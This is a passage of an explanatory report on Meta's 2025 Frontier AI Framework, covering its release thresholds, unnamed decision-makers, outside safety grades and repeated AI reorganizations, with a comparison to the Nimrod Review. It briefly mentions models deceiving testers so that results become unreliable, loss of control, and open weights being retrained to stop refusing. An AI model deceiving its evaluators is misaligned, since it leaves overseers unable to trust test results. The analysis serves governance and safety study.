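# Meta's 2025 AI reorganizations and responsibility for its Frontier AI Framework

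## Safety frameworks, open weights and what happens to duties in a reorganization

Meta, which develops the Llama language models, published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework sets out rules for deciding when an advanced model is too dangerous to release. Over the next 22 months, Meta reorganized its AI division several times, cut jobs in it and published later versions of the framework under new names. Rules like these depend on particular people to run the tests and read the results, and on someone with the authority to block a release. If those people move or leave, the rules can remain published while nobody carries them out.

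### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it will look for in frontier models (the most capable models of their day) and what it will do if it finds any. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by March 2025, including Meta's.

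Most safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company describes how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by automating attacks on computer networks. From that it derives a threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would become severe. It then tests the model, trying to draw out its full abilities because a weak test would understate the danger. A model that comes near the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and if those are inadequate, the company holds back the release or stops development. METR found conditions for halting a release in eight of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in seven; Meta's had both. Companies have no agreed measure of acceptable risk, so each sets its own limit.

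Many of the twelve followed from a promise made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced at the time that Meta and fifteen other companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would regard a risk as "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025, which explains why Meta's framework and several others came out that February.

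In the sixth commitment of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by ETO AGORA, signatories undertook to develop and keep reviewing their "internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. A company that published thresholds but put nobody in charge of applying them would break this promise. But the sixth commitment does not require a company to publish who holds the roles or to tell anyone when the holder changes, though signatories also promised in general terms to be open about how they carry out the commitments. A company could keep the promise entirely in private, and an outsider would have trouble distinguishing that from neglect. METR found accountability provisions in ten of the twelve policies, again including Meta's, but it counted "intentions" to set up oversight,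 which is a low bar.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers to send questions to the model. Meta instead let almost anyone who accepted Llama's license download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, attributed Llama 2's popularity to this approach, which let developers build a chatbot more cheaply than with OpenAI's or Google's models and customize it more freely.

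Nobody can take back an open-weight release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a flaw overnight or shut the model down. Once the weights are out, the developer can remove its own download page, but existing copies will keep working, and filters on its servers don't affect copies running elsewhere. People who have the weights can also train the model further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

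Open release fits awkwardly with the frameworks. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, including Meta's, have measures to prevent theft of the weights, because anyone who has the weights has the model. An open release deliberately gives the weights to everyone. Some frameworks also provide for more testing after release, which makes sense for a model on the company's own servers because the company can withdraw it if the results are bad. It can't withdraw weights it has already published, so a bad result can do little except inform the decision about the next model. This doesn't make open release a mistake in general, since most models are nowhere near a catastrophic threshold and outside researchers learn a lot from having the weights. But it does mean that safety depends almost entirely on one decision made before publication, and therefore on whoever makes it.

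### Meta's AI teams at the start of 2025

Meta's AI work at the start of 2025 had three main parts. Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) was the long-standing laboratory, with a record in machine translation, computer vision and game-playing systems. Joelle Pineau, whom the Associated Press (2025) described as Meta's vice president for AI research, ran it, and its founder, Yann LeCun, was chief AI scientist. The generative AI group (GenAI) built Llama and the chatbots. It began as a product team that Meta set up in February 2023 under the vice president Ahmad Al-Dahle, who reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, as Axios reported in *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). The product teams used narrower AI to recommend posts, suggest whom to tag in a photo, and detect fake accounts and extremist material. In June 2022, Meta had moved the AI specialists behind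 that work into its product engineering team, the Responsible AI organization into a team for social impact, and FAIR into Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses (Meta, 2022).

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved FAIR into the product organization. Pineau and LeCun, who had reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, now reported to Cox, according to Heath's *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*. The size of the change is not entirely clear. Kahn described it as a merger of FAIR and GenAI into a single group, while Zuckerberg told Heath that he was only bringing two labs "adjacent" and did not expect it to feel very different. Later events favor Zuckerberg's version, since FAIR was still a separate unit when Cox sent out a new structure for the other AI teams in May 2025, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with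 OpenAI and Google* (2025). LeCun reported to Cox until the larger reorganization that summer, according to Fortune (2025).

In January 2025 the research laboratory and the group that made Llama both reported to the executive in charge of products. A reporting line shows who can fund or overrule a team, but not who signs off on a model. In the memo that Heath obtained, Cox mentioned a "streamlined development process" that would handle legal, policy and brand questions consistently, but in the passage Heath printed he did not say who would run it.

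### Management of change and the Nimrod Review

Some hazardous industries have a routine for reorganizations. They call it management of change: before moving posts and teams around, the organization works out which safety duties those posts carry and where each duty will go. Britain's civil nuclear industry has had a formal requirement of this kind since April 2000, after incidents the year before at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland. The Ministry of Defence adopted a similar rule in 2006. Under it, whoever proposes a significant change must first record how the critical safety work gets done at present, then analyze what the change would do to it and justify going ahead. They must finish all this before anything moves, and review the effects afterward. (The Seoul signatories promised to keep their governance under review, which is weaker. They can do that without assessing anything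 in advance.)

By 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence had been reorganizing for eight years. On September 2 of that year, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led a two-year inquiry, whose report the government published in October 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. Its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes what the reorganizations had done to airworthiness, the work of keeping aircraft safe to fly.

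Much of the pressure was financial. After a defense review in 1998, the ministry merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force into one organization. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting output costs by 20% in about five years. He did not assess how this might affect safety. No rule yet required him to, but Haddon-Cave criticized him because he thought responsible leadership did. By the middle of 2002 the organization had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives under way. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, found that it had met about a quarter of the target with nearly half the time gone, and he sped up the cuts. He told the inquiry that he had had "no idea" whether the targets were achievable. None of the twelve top-level risks in his organization's business plan for 2003 concerned safety.

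Meanwhile it became harder to say who was responsible for airworthiness. In the 1990s the Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force had overall responsibility for it across every fleet. He chaired regular reviews in which the officers in charge of each type of aircraft had to defend its condition. The ministry abolished the post in 2000, and the reviews ended. Day-to-day authority went to about 100 project teams, whose leaders also had to deliver on time and within budget. George Baber, the leader of the Nimrod team, received a letter in 2003 delegating his responsibilities to him; airworthiness was the last of its 31 paragraphs. In January 2005 the ministry's own aviation safety center concluded that the system looked "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional". That April the ministry removed the layer of senior officers between team leaders and the top of the delegation chain. Baber told the inquiry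 he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave called the risk "orphaned", with "everyone involved but no-one responsible".

Haddon-Cave called the organizational failures a significant cause of the accident, but conceded that he could not easily trace particular effects to each of the ten changes that had weakened the system. The removal of that senior layer, for example, did not affect the Nimrod's safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that an aircraft is safe for its intended use), because the team had already finished it and missed the danger. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he set out seven steps to the loss over some 30 years, starting with poor design in the 1960s. Reorganization and funding cuts were one of the seven. He objected only to change that nobody had planned with safety in mind.

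Auditors reviewed the Nimrod team's safety management in 2004 and 2005 and were largely satisfied both times. The team had procedures, and audits in those years tended to check whether staff had the right ones and followed them.

### Four jobs behind the word "ownership"

When a company says that some executive "owns" safety, it could mean any of four jobs:

- Writing the rules. This person sets the thresholds and decides when to amend them.
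- Running the tests. This team finds out what a model can do, and needs enough time and computing power to do it properly.
- Approving the release. This person reads the results and decides whether the model goes out, and in what form, including whether anyone may download the weights.
- Checking the approver. Somebody who does not answer to the approver, such as a board committee, an outside auditor or a regulator, looks at whether the decision followed the rules.

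A reorganization can damage any one of these and leave the others intact. If the company breaks up the testing team, the approver may still sign off on releases, but with less evidence. The testers can also keep producing reports after the approver leaves, when nobody has the authority to act on them.

The four jobs need not belong to four people. In his speech, Haddon-Cave called for independence in regulation, auditing, enforcement and the setting of safety policy, but the arrangement he most admired, the Chief Engineer's, put policy, reviews and audits largely under one officer. He warned against letting a project leader with a deadline and a budget also serve as the engineer responsible for safety, as Baber did. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be an executive who has to ship a model and also decides whether it is safe to ship. Whether Meta had such an executive, and who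 held each of the four jobs, may have changed from month to month, so both questions need a separate answer for each date from February 2025 on.

The Nimrod inquiry could answer questions like these because it had minutes of meetings, letters of delegation and audit reports, and because generals answered its questions. The public record on Meta is mostly what the company has chosen to publish, plus press reports, some of which draw on leaked memos. If a public document names nobody for a job, perhaps nobody held it, or perhaps Meta left the name out. Haddon-Cave also knew that an aircraft had burned, and could work backward from the fire to the decisions that mattered. No such accident has followed Meta's reorganizations, so the Nimrod case can suggest what to ask about Meta but is not evidence that anything there went wrong.

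## February 2025: the Frontier AI Framework and its unnamed decision-makers

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025. The framework applied to future models that would match or exceed the most capable models at the time (Meta, 2025). Meta expected to revise it, but version 1.1 was still the company's published policy in December 2025, when METR updated its comparison of the twelve companies. The framework was therefore in effect when Meta reorganized its AI teams that year.

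### Six outcomes to prevent

Meta based its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, whereas many AI companies define theirs by dangerous abilities. It then worked out "threat scenarios", ways an attacker might use a model to bring those outcomes about. Each scenario covers an essential part of the path to the outcome, so if a model can't get an attacker through that part, Meta concludes that the model can't lead to the catastrophe.

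An outcome had to meet four criteria to get onto the list. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one threat scenario along that path. It had to be catastrophic, with large, devastating and possibly irreversible effects. It had to be "net new", meaning that it could not already be achieved with existing tools at the same scale, for the same cost or by the same kind of attacker. And the harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short and testable, but they leave out any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate.

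Six outcomes met the criteria, three of them in computer crime:

- a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, from the break-in to the ransom demand or the theft of critical secrets;
- automated discovery and exploitation of serious flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them;
- widespread economic damage from long-running scams, with a model handling everything from the first message to the movement of the money.

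The bar for these scenarios is high. The software flaws, for instance, must take expert human teams a month or more, on average, to find. A model that let a mediocre criminal attack twice as many companies, but still needed the criminal to help carry out each attack, would not complete the corporate-network scenario, though it might count as partial help.

The other three concern chemical and biological weapons:

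- known weapons of medium impact coming within reach of people with low or moderate skill;
- highly skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons comparable to known agents;
- highly skilled groups developing high-impact biological weapons with new properties.

Meta published short descriptions of the scenarios and examples of the abilities each would require, such as PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty. It withheld the detailed steps because it had not settled how to balance openness against security. That is a fair reason, but without the steps, outsiders can't check whether the tests match the scenarios.

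### Three thresholds and the "uniquely enable" test

After testing, Meta assigns a model to one of three risk thresholds. The thresholds depend partly on uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to cause a given harm compared with the tools they already have.

| Threshold | What the model does | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development | A small number of experts |
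| High | Gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario without enabling any in full | Does not release the model; works to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team |
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | May release the model | Depends on the release plan |

The critical threshold depends on the word "uniquely". Meta explained in an appendix that a model meets the test if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". That is very hard to show, because testers would have to rule out every other way for the attacker to succeed, including a rival company's model, a hired specialist and a few more months of effort. The test also gets harder to meet as capable models multiply. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, an attacker denied one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither is critical.

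The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants binding safety evaluations, raised this problem soon after publication. It asked whether a model would still meet the threshold if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Version 1.1 is unclear on this. Meta dropped the phrase in version 2 and asked instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

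A similar problem affects the high threshold. In an uplift study, Meta would compare people who have the new model with a control group that has only existing resources, including "existing AI models". The baseline therefore rises whenever Meta or any other company releases a better model. Each model in a series of open releases could give only modest uplift over the one before, even as the total help available to an attacker grew a great deal. There is a good argument for measuring risk this way, since withholding an ability that everyone already has prevents very little. But that argument depends on someone having judged the earlier releases correctly.

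The distinction between high and critical risk is also unclear. Meta's cyber scenarios include low cost as a condition, so a model that made an attack far cheaper might give "significant uplift" toward an attack that was already possible, or might "uniquely enable" the cheap version. With the same evidence, one group of reviewers could rate the risk as high and another as critical.

Meta can revise a critical finding. If a model appears to enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers between the attacker and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new threat scenarios covering that barrier to the framework and reassesses the model, which may then drop from critical to high. This makes sense when the barrier is solid, such as a material that almost nobody can obtain. But it means Meta would be rewriting its rules while the development of an expensive model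 depended on the result.

### From the first plan to the release decision

Meta divided the process into three stages, which it called anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide.

At the start, staff discuss the planned model's expected abilities, its intended uses and benefits, and the computing power it will require. They compare the model with existing ones from Meta and elsewhere and pick a "reference class" of similar models. This choice guides much of what follows, including which tests they run and which safeguards they consider. If they expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they also study in advance what new threats it might create. Separately, Meta holds periodic workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to look for outcomes and scenarios it has missed.

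Testers first check whether an early version of the model has the abilities that a threat scenario would require. If it doesn't, training continues and they keep monitoring it. If it does, they test whether the model could enable the scenario itself. They may also run uplift studies, which help to distinguish high risk from moderate risk. The tests should account for extra tools that an attacker might attach to the model and for how Meta plans to release it. Meta set no fixed list of tests and no numerical pass mark because it considered the science of evaluation too young for either. Alongside the tests, a broader "AI risk assessment" records the risks, the safeguards and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

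In the last stage, the relevant research or product teams review the residual risk, and a multidisciplinary team joins them "as needed". Then "a leadership team" asks for more testing or information, requires more safeguards or improvements, or approves the release. Meta did not list refusal as an option. A high rating should block the release anyway, and so would a demand for safeguards that nobody can supply, but it is unclear whether anyone could reject a model that the tests had rated moderate.

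### Who holds the four jobs

Meta identified the people who approve a release only as "a leadership team." In a footnote, it wrote that "senior-level decision-makers" approve the final assessment of uplift. These may or may not be the same people. Meta gave no titles, named no team or deputies, and did not explain what happens if the members disagree.

Version 1.1 assigns only one of the four jobs that make up "ownership", approving the release, and does so only vaguely. For another, writing the rules, Meta said it expected to update the framework as the technology changed but did not specify who could approve an amendment. That gap matters most for a critical model, because a new scenario could lower its rating.

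The Frontier AI Framework treats running the tests as shared work and names no owner. The risk assessment may draw on engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, legal and policy staff, plus "company leaders from multiple disciplines" and sometimes outside experts. Meta mentioned that FAIR and its product teams had long developed and released AI, but it didn't make either responsible for testing. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the framework whether Meta had a single testing team or, if it did, which reorganization would break it up.

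Nobody is responsible for checking the leadership team's approval decisions. Outside experts can advise before a decision, and outside researchers can examine an open model afterward, but neither group can establish whether the team followed the rules. The teams that built the model may also be among those reviewing its residual risk. Chris Cox, the product chief, oversaw both FAIR and the Llama group. It is not public whether he sat on the leadership team, but if he did, he could have been responsible for both shipping a model and approving it.

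Other companies were more specific. In its December 2025 comparison, METR quoted Anthropic's promise to maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company designs and carries out its policy effectively. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, listed the four posts on its governance board. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said its chief executive had delegated to its chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe. The South Korean company Naver left final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee.

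If Anthropic's officer resigned, outsiders would know there was a vacancy to fill, but they would have no way of knowing that Meta's leadership team had lost anyone, even if half its members resigned. Still, a published title doesn't guarantee that the holder has time or power, as George Baber's letter of delegation for the Nimrod showed. A committee can also keep working after a member leaves, which is an advantage in a company that reorganizes often.

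### A worked example

Suppose Meta is training a model whose weights it plans to publish. In a test, novices with the model complete six of the ten steps in a difficult biological procedure, while novices without it complete three. Nobody completes the last four steps, so the model has not enabled a full threat scenario. If the extra help counts as significant, the model is high risk under the framework, and Meta should not release it.

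The first difficulty could arise before any of this comes to light. At the planning stage, staff might place the model in a reference class with open models that nobody considers dangerous, and skip the special study of new threats because they don't expect the model to go far beyond the frontier. Partway through training, its biology scores might then climb faster than those of the other models in the class. Someone would have to decide that the original comparison was wrong and that the model needs more tests. The developers would probably notice first, but they would also have a launch to prepare. Naming a head of testing with the power to reclassify the model would settle who decides.

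Early tests then show that the model has some of the abilities the scenario requires but is weak in others. Meta tests the scenario itself only if a group of experts decides, by discussion, that performance is "sufficient". An uplift study would give better evidence, but under version 1.1 deeper testing only "may" include one. Such a study needs human volunteers, costs money and takes time, so somebody must be able to order it and delay the launch until the results arrive.

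Suppose the study produces the result above. The senior-level decision-makers must judge whether six steps against three is a significant difference. If they decide it is, Meta keeps the weights; otherwise, it may publish them. A cautious executive would point to the three additional steps, and a more relaxed one to the four that nobody completed. The choice of control group also matters. If the novices in that group had used an earlier open model, they might have managed five steps. With no numerical threshold, the outcome depends on who makes the decision. A named approver, and a named deputy for when the approver is away, would matter most here.

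If they settle on high, Meta has to look for safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. Meta gave four examples of safeguards, and most suit a model on its own servers better than one that people can download:

- Fine-tuning (further training) and misuse filters give little protection once people control their own copies.
- Sanctions screening and geographic blocks can limit who downloads the model from Meta, but not who receives a copy later.
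- A staged release gives others time to prepare. If the last stage is open weights, the risk is still there at the end.

Meta could instead keep the model inside its own products, where filters might be good enough for a moderate rating. The product team might accept that, but whoever had promised developers an open model might object. Somebody senior to both has to choose, and version 1.1 does not identify that person.

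The file goes last to the leadership team, and two passages in the framework conflict at this stage. In the first, Meta commits to weighing benefits as well as risks for any model below the critical threshold, which on its face includes high-risk models. In the second, it says it will not release a high-risk model externally. The second passage is more specific and should take precedence, but an executive who badly wanted to release such a model could cite the first. Version 1.1 does not provide for a board committee or an outside auditor to check which reading the team used.

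### Criticism and Meta's case

The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's concession that some models might be too dangerous to release, which was notable because the company had campaigned hard for open AI. Apart from the word "uniquely", its main complaint was that Meta's framework covered only misuse by people. It found this strange when experts expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be a major trend of 2025.

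METR's March 2025 comparison also shows the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon all covered models that could automate AI research, and Naver and xAI covered loss of control. Meta did mention automated research, but as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities, and it treated deception by a model as a possible source of unreliable test results. Meta's framework did not include a separate outcome for a model acting dangerously without a human attacker until version 2.

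The center also objected that a model must have "all" of the enabling capabilities before it reaches a threshold, so a model that helped with one important step could fall below it. This is partly right. The requirement applies to the early screening test, and a model that gives major help with one step could still meet the definition of "high." But the screening test is the main trigger for closer study, so a model that doesn't meet the test could be rated high only if someone ordered an uplift study for another reason.

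The framework's vague safeguards are another weakness. Meta did not match its four example safeguards to particular threats or explain how well a safeguard must work before a high-risk model counts as moderate-risk. It promised to protect critical models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which could allow it to limit protection because of cost.

Meta argued that thresholds based on outcomes should last longer, because abilities change quickly while the catastrophes worth preventing stay much the same. Such thresholds also avoid penalizing a model for knowledge that has many harmless uses. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this approach some support. It describes outcome-based thresholds as a way to link a model to the ultimate harm by testing how far the model would help an attacker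 complete a defined scenario. But it also found that the biosafety thresholds companies had published were mostly slight variations on one another, so Meta's method may have been less distinctive in practice than in principle.

Meta also argued for openness. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, it described open release as a source of competition, cheap technology and American leadership, and said that open-sourcing AI was "not optional". It added that its own understanding of risk improves when independent researchers examine open models. That benefit is real, but the researchers examine each model after Meta has decided to release it.

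Weighing benefits is also reasonable, because a company that counted only risks would never release anything. But Meta admitted that some of these judgments are subjective and that nobody can measure the benefits precisely.

### What outside graders found

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management, scored version 1.1 in detail. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains the scale: a company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100% for exemplary practice, across 65 criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) reproduces the scores as they stood on June 24, 2025, with equal weight for each of the four categories:

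| Company | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 40% | 48% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 34% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Meta | 33% | 36% | 19% | 15% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 31% | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| xAI | 5% | 31% | 18% | 23% | 19% |

SaferAI gave Meta the best scores of the five for identifying and analyzing risks and the worst for governance. Meta earned 90% for publishing models of how each risk could arise, and 90% for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, the highest mark on that criterion. It also tied with Anthropic at 75% for its release-decision procedure. But it got 10% for assigning an owner to each risk, and nothing for having an executive risk officer, a central risk function, an internal audit of AI governance or oversight by a board committee. SaferAI thought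 Meta had one of the better procedures for deciding but had published very little about who would carry it out.

These scores rate a document, so Meta could have had an excellent risk officer and still received 0% for not mentioning one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, acknowledged the same limit in its own index.

The institute's index draws on SaferAI's analysis but uses a separate panel of experts, who grade companies from A to F. In July 2025 Meta received a D overall (1.06 on a scale where an A is worth 4) and a D+ for its safety framework. On the panel's scale for frameworks, a D means low confidence that the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The reviewers praised Meta's provisions for ongoing monitoring and threat modeling, but one gave extra weight to governance and the treatment of risks, arguing that understanding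 a risk is "kind of moot" if "no one has point and power".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) again gave Meta a D overall (1.10) and a D+ for its framework. Google DeepMind, which had also received a D+ for its framework in July, moved up to a C+. Meta's governance grade rose from D- to D, but the institute had changed the panel and some of the indicators, so the rise may not reflect better governance. The institute's full December report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds among the companies it assessed, but said that Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high and that "decision-making authority remains unclear".

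The institute collected evidence for that edition until November 8, 2025, nine months after Meta published the framework. Among other improvements, it recommended clearer authority over development and deployment safeguards, oversight bodies with real power and more caution about releasing model weights. Meta had not answered the institute's survey, where it could have named who made decisions under the framework.

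### Llama 4's safety documentation

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after it published the framework. If the framework applied, the release implies a moderate rating, because Meta had ruled out releasing anything rated higher. Meta might instead have considered Llama 4 less capable than the leading models and therefore outside the framework. Whether Meta formally assigned the model a threshold is unconfirmed.

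Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index found little public evidence from Meta on catastrophic risks. The institute gathered material for the index from March 24 to June 24, a period that includes the release of Llama 4. The reviewers concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four companies, including Meta, lacked basic documentation on critical risks. Meta received a D for risk assessment, while xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received an F.

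The institute advised Meta to publish its test results in future model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, performance and limits. In December it was still asking Meta for more substantive model cards and a clearer account of its methods. In version 1.1, Meta had planned to keep sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers, but it had not promised to publish a model's threshold, the evidence for it or the names of the people who approved the release.

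## April to November 2025: Llama 4, repeated restructuring and the October job cuts

Llama 4 disappointed Meta's managers as well as many of its users, and the company spent much of the next seven months reorganizing the teams behind it. Any of these changes could have moved someone with duties under the Frontier AI Framework. Meta had never said who those people were, so outsiders had to infer how the changes affected them from leaked memos, reporting lines and departures.

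### A disputed score

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and ran into trouble within days over its entry on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that AI companies often cite. Meta had entered a version of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, that it had tuned to please human voters, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

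LMArena responded on April 8 that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model, and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons (Willison, 2025). In these, according to The Decoder (2025), the customized version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena then ranked the ordinary version, which finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rival companies' models, most of which were not new. One user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

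Meta had a partial defense. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in its entry's name. But readers could not tell from the name that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

The customized Maverick was also one of many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site in March 2025, just before the release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google, the next most active company, had 10 on the main site. LMArena allowed this, although it had no official policy saying so. Testing many variants and publishing only the best result can inflate a company's score. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score includes some random error, the highest score will be, on average,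 about two standard deviations above the true value. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the highest scorer would be genuine.

LeCun was blunter when he left the company, telling the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarizes the interview. LeCun was well placed to hear what the team had done, but he also said he had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

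Safety tests have the same weakness, because somebody chooses which version of a model to test and which results to pass on. A developer benefits from a high score on Chatbot Arena and from a low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Nobody has shown that Meta picked a flattering version for a safety test. The Arena ranking was corrected because an outside organization held the data and could run the ordinary model itself, but version 1.1 of the framework gave no outsider a comparable role before a release.

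Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had also repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and had no "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) when OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others already had one. By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. That group had built Llama, so if its members also ran Llama's safety tests, the people who knew those tests best had just lost their standing in the company.

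### Pineau's exit and the May split

Joelle Pineau announced her departure from FAIR on April 1, days before Llama 4 came out. She had been at Meta for eight years and would stay until May 30. In her farewell message, quoted in Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure*, she wrote that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work" and made no complaint about the company. Hemmadi (2025) asked Meta who would replace her but got no direct answer (*Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*). By August, Rob Fergus was the head of FAIR.

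It isn't public whether Pineau belonged to the "leadership team" that approved releases under the framework. As head of the research laboratory, she would have been an obvious candidate, and she would have brought a researcher's view to a decision otherwise made by product executives. If she was a member, Meta had two months' notice to replace her.

On May 27, three days before Pineau's last day, Chris Cox split the generative AI organization in two. Connor Hayes took charge of AI products, including the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel became joint heads of AGI Foundations, which covered the Llama models and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed outside the new structure, but one of its multimedia teams moved to AGI Foundations. Meta cut no jobs, and no executives left as part of the change.

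Cox wrote in his memo, which Axios obtained, that he wanted to give each organization "more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". This is sensible management, and making dependencies explicit is close to what a safety engineer would ask for. A safety review of a new Llama model would be one such dependency, since one team trains the model and another releases it to users. It is unknown whether Cox's staff ever wrote down who was responsible for that review, and they had little time, because the structure lasted five weeks before Zuckerberg placed a new division above it.

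### The Scale AI deal and the June memo

Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, to run the new division. Scale labels the data that AI models learn from, and in mid-June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the company (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025). The stake carried no voting rights, and only a handful of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would move to Meta (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025).

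On June 30 Zuckerberg told staff that Wang was now Meta's Chief AI Officer, the first person to hold that title, and would lead Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). The division included the foundations team, the product teams, FAIR and a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead MSL with Wang and head products and applied research. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) noted that Wang was not a computer scientist and that this might not go over well with Meta's researchers, many of whom had already left.

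Fortune published the memo in full. In it, Zuckerberg introduced eleven new researchers, mostly from OpenAI and Google, and briefly described each one's past work in areas such as training models, image generation, voice, reasoning and synthetic data. He credited none of them with work on safety. He planned to continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while the new laboratory tried to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He did not mention the Frontier AI Framework, tests for dangerous abilities or who would approve a release.

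A memo welcoming new hires wouldn't normally cover any of that, so the omission is weak evidence about what Meta did internally. But the memo announced a large change for the framework. Cox had overseen both FAIR and the Llama group since January 2024, and if he had a part in approving releases, someone now had to decide whether it would stay with him or move to Wang. Zuckerberg left even some ordinary duties open. He wrote that Friedman would work with "Connor", presumably Hayes, to define his role.

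MSL did hire at least one senior person for safety. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reports that Summer Yue, Scale's vice president of research, joined in July to work on safety and on alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* adds that she had been director of safety and standards at Scale. Neither source is strong, and they don't describe what she could decide at Meta. An alignment expert might run the tests, advise the people who read the results, or do long-term research with no part in releases.

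Later that month, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven recruits, chief scientist of MSL (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). Zhao had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. VentureBeat wrote at the time that FAIR would remain separate from the new laboratory.

### August: four groups under Wang

FAIR did not stay separate for long. On August 19 Wang sent out another memo, dividing MSL into four groups:

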